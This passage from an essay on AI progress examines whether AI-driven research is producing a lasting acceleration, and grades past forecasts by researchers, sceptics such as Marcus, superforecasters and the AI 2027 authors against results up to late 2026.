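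Revenue has so far helped pay for the expansion. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing 10 times a year and OpenAI 3 to 4 times, so the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had grown faster than before.

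Reinforcement learning will probably contribute less to the pace as well. When it used a small fraction of a company's compute, developers could scale it up very quickly by moving chips from other work. Once it takes a large fraction, it can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Scores on the ECI showed no slowdown up to November 2026, so either reinforcement learning still had room to grow or something else was sustaining the pace.

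Data could similarly hold progress back. Developers can filter the bad text out of their web data only once. They can keep making new exercises for later stages of training, with AI's help, but this works best where a program can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a *narrow* acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI would keep getting better at software, mathematics and improving its own training methods, while progress on less self-contained work stayed slow. Those narrow abilities are enough to keep the feedback loop running, at least until the company needs income from customers who want other abilities.

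Governments and companies could also slow AI down on purpose. Tadepalli thinks the large role of experimental compute strengthens the case for regulations that restrict it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that, if progress still depends on more computing power, even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow AI indirectly, because revenue would grow more slowly and leave less money for chips.

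### How to recognise a lasting acceleration

The most useful measurement would be how much each new model helps researchers. METR could repeat its randomised trial with successive models and compare the gain with the rise in their ECI scores. If each point adds more to research than the one before, and the figure passes the threshold, the acceleration should last. If the figure stays at 5% or falls, most of the acceleration is coming from growth in staff and chips.

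A bigger training run or a new technique should make capabilities jump, or at most improve at a new steady pace, whereas a strong feedback loop should make the pace itself rise with each generation of models. But a steady pace would not rule out feedback. If Cotra is right that maintaining the same pace takes more and more help from AI as ideas become harder to find, several years at twice the old rate would mean that AI's contribution had grown throughout.

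Slower growth in chip supplies would make it easier to tell the explanations apart. Whitfill's model predicts that progress would slow in proportion. If progress continued at its present rate instead, that would mean AI was finding ways to do without the extra compute, which would be strong evidence for the feedback argument.

It would also help to know which parts of the work AI is improving. Gains from speeding up existing code suggest a temporary spurt because they have a limit, while there is no obvious limit to gains from new network designs and better ways of making training data. If the acceleration is lasting, agents in METR's NanoGPT test should keep finding improvements after the first few thousand dollars of spending. Anthropic already has some of the relevant evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks that it removed from METR's report.

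## What experts and forecasters predicted, and what happened

Anyone can check old predictions, unlike the evidence that Anthropic withheld. If deep learning is only scaled-up pattern recognition, sceptics should have been able to name tasks at which it would keep failing. If progress is accelerating, forecasts that extended earlier trends should have been too low.

This test is weaker than it seems, because people remember the striking hits and misses. If 200 people each publish a forecast with a 2% chance of looking prophetic by luck, the chance that at least one of them will is

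$$1-0.98^{200}\approx 98\%$$

Many predictions are also too vague to be proven wrong. Someone who predicts that AI will hit a wall, without giving a date or a task, can always say it hasn't happened yet. And forecasters who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes, so ten wrong forecasts may come from one misjudgement.

### How far researchers thought they had come

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, began asking researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his own area, reasoning with probabilities, had covered 5–10% of the distance with no noticeable acceleration. Over 30 years he saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance.

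Hanson then put the question to other experienced researchers he met socially, perhaps a dozen or so. Most thought their subfield had covered less than 10% of the distance, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), and only one, in the slowest-moving subfield, had noticed any acceleration. If a subfield covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in 20 years and keeps to that pace, the time remaining is

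$$20\times\frac{1-f}{f}\ \text{years}$$

which is 180 years for 10% and 380 years for 5%.

Hanson's sample was tiny and made up of people he happened to meet, but the assumptions matter more. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* lists two: that progress continues at the average rate people have observed, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The second has held up badly. Translation, speech and vision were separate subfields in 2012, but one kind of network now does all three, so a method from a fast subfield can speed up progress in slower ones.

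People may also have answered the two questions on different scales. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that some researchers might see steady exponential growth and not call it acceleration. If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance and that share doubles every four years, it will cover the rest in about 17 years, rather than the 380 years implied by a constant rate of progress.

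AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, got a very different answer from a larger group in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those asked to compare the two halves of their career, 67% thought progress had been faster in the second half and 10% in the first.

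Both results can be right. The median career in the 2016 survey was six years, so the second half of a typical respondent's career began around 2013, just after AlexNet. Hanson looked for people with 20 years' experience, many of whom worked in subfields that deep learning had not yet reached. The 2016 respondents were better placed to notice the change deep learning brought, but six years is too short to tell whether an acceleration will last.

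### How the expected dates moved

The same surveys asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the figure at 36.6 years, so the expected date had moved only about two years earlier in six years. ChatGPT then came out, and a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers gave a date of 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey.

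Before ChatGPT, opinion did not move steadily in one direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents, with 49 pairs of answers matched across the two surveys. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

The exact years are not very reliable. When the 2023 survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for full automation was 2116 instead of 2047, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that even the date from a single question depends on several choices by the analyst, who has to fit a curve to the few probabilities each person gave and then decide how to combine the curves.

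Forecasts of specific achievements are easier to check. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged that the researchers had been about right overall, with as many forecasts too early as too late. By then, AI could write a school essay but couldn't yet fold laundry.

Later forecasts about mathematics were much less accurate. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI systems did it in 2026. This error of about 28 years concerns a single milestone, and one unusually well suited to automatic checking. But these experts already knew about ChatGPT and the first reasoning model, so ignorance of language models can't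 explain the error.

### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus published his best-known sceptical essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", in March 2022. Exactly two years later Marcus went through about 20 of its claims, marked most of them "still true" or pending, and marked none of them false. The main ones had fared less evenly by late 2026:

| Claim in 2022 | Marcus's score in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
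|---|---|---|
| AI has not replaced a single radiologist | Still true | The profession survives, though its work is changing |
| Nothing comes near a household robot that safely handles varied requests | Still true | Stands |
| Deep learning makes stupid errors | Still true | Stands, though the errors are rarer |
| It works best where rough results will do | Still true | Overtaken in mathematics, where one wrong step ruins a proof |
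| AI that reads legal documents and gives medical advice may not be near | Pending | Largely overtaken for well-defined tasks, less so for unsupervised work |
| Investment in scaling may not produce safe driverless cars | Pending | Overtaken in some cities |
| Scaling laws may not hold forever | Still true | Cannot fail as worded |
| Joining neural networks to symbols is promising | Pending | Partly borne out by models that use code and proof checkers |

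Marcus's claim about radiologists was a reply to Geoffrey Hinton, who had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a report from August 2026 that AI has reshaped the job without eliminating it. Marcus was right about this because reading scans is only part of what a radiologist does.

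His scoring was generous elsewhere. In 2024 he wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, but Waymo, Google's sister company, had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020 and in San Francisco since 2023. Several of the claims he marked "still true" described GPT-3, a model from 2020, so later progress could not make them false.

The title did the most to shape people's expectations, and it was wrong as a forecast of what deep learning could do. Marcus wrote in 2024 that he would soften it slightly, since he had meant that progress in some directions doesn't bring progress in all of them. He also thought a plateau was increasingly likely, and cited Bill Gates, Sam Altman and others who had raised the possibility. By November 2026, the main measures of ability had shown no plateau. A clearer test came in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted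 rapid progress in AI mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together 80 *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and 89 experts. They spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another, and finished a month before ChatGPT came out. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Google's Gemini reached that standard in July 2025.

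The result was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' figure as on the superforecasters', which is modest evidence in the experts' favour. One surprise doesn't prove that the superforecasters were bad at forecasting AI progress, because someone who makes 43 accurate forecasts of 2.3% should expect one of the events to happen. People who worried about fast progress didn't clearly foresee the result either. In a public exchange in early 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance below 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

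More recent forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, later compared his own forecasts and other people's with the results:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
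| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two test-score forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He says many of his errors came from one judgement. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. The four errors in the table are therefore closer to one shared mistake than to four independent ones, though they are still relevant to the claim of acceleration because the mistake was about whether the speed-up would last.

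Todd made most of his formal forecasts for a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year study of experts, superforecasters and the public. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises one of the panel's questions, which asked panellists to predict how many of them would later choose each of three scenarios. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, and corrected this after the complaint.

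### Forecasters who expected too much

Experts have been overconfident about AI since the field began. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly 40.

Driverless cars are the best-known recent case of progress arriving later than predicted. Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was about a year away, as a reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* complains. In 2016 Lyft's president expected most of the company's rides to be in autonomous cars within five years. By 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week, but only in a handful of American cities. Prototypes had driven well on ordinary roads long before that, but rare events were the hard part. A car that fails once in 10,000 miles can look excellent in a demonstration, while American drivers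 cover roughly 80 million miles for every death.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four more failures among five settled predictions: Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The only correct prediction was the one about the olympiad medal. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so this success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

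The Ledger counts a missed deadline as a failure whether the event comes a few months late or never, while Todd measures the delay. This is why its results seem to conflict with his finding that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He found that things they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. An error of that size matters a lot to an investor planning the next year, but little in an argument over whether AGI is decades away.

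Some researchers who expected rapid progress noted when it fell short. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen a fairly strong case that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress had still sped up by roughly half, with horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically.

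### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo made longer and more specific predictions than most people. In August 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. It anticipated $100 million training runs, restrictions on chip exports, models that work through intermediate steps, and useful AI assistants. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it reads like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

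The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he is not a neutral judge. But Williams, who doubts the forecasts of imminent superintelligence, also thinks the story has held up surprisingly well. It did contain clear errors. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened on nearly the scale he described. People pay attention to the story partly because it turned out to be largely accurate, so it is better evidence that trends were visible in 2021 than that Kokotajlo can foresee 2030.

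His second scenario, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone knew how its predictions would turn out. Published in April 2025, it described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review of their own work, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

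### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has moved its dates both earlier and later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* changed Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

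Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger change in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028.

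The crucial number is how much faster AI itself has made progress. If Anthropic's pace is $p$ times its old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra, AI's contribution alone gives a pace of

$$1+0.8\,(p-1)$$

METR's measured value of 1.9 corresponds to about 1.7, the figure the forecasters use. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. When they kept only the versions of the model that matched it, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in how well AI chooses experiments, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

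A result so unlikely under the model could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. The forecasters looked mainly for faults in the model. But METR would not have been surprised by a true pace of 1.3. With that pace, the formula gives 1.24, which would support much less of the revision. Several of the simpler methods also use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

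Other forecasters also brought their dates forward. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, and links the new forecasts to AI's growing role in research. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also asks why a single report changed so many minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Because so many of these revisions followed that report, they are roughly one piece of evidence, and all of them would be weaker if its estimate proved too high.

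### Sceptics of speed and scale

A growing group of sceptics accepts most of the results but disputes the predictions about what will follow. Williams argues that the forecasts need unusually strong evidence because they imply the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years, and such changes are rare. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people lived. But Williams doesn't find any of the sceptical arguments decisive, and thinks governments should take the possibility of superintelligence seriously even if they doubt it.

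Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whom Williams counts among these responsible sceptics, makes a more detailed argument with Sayash Kapoor in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the products people build with them and from organisations' use of those products. Each stage has its own delays. Factories had access to electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect hospitals and banks to adopt AI slowly too where mistakes could do serious harm, however well it does on tests.

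The record so far fits much of this. Radiologists still have jobs, driverless cars are spreading one city at a time, and Todd notes that forecasters who expected no large effect on economic output or total employment by now were right. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July is under 0.1% of world output. But that revenue arrived sooner than the superforecasters expected, so adoption is not slow by every measure. The Ledger cites a Stanford study in which employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 19% relative to others.

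People can agree about future test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores indicate an AI's ability to do real work, so a correct forecast of next year's scores would not settle their argument.

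The delays Narayanan describes also affect some uses of AI less than others. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures or regulators to approve it.
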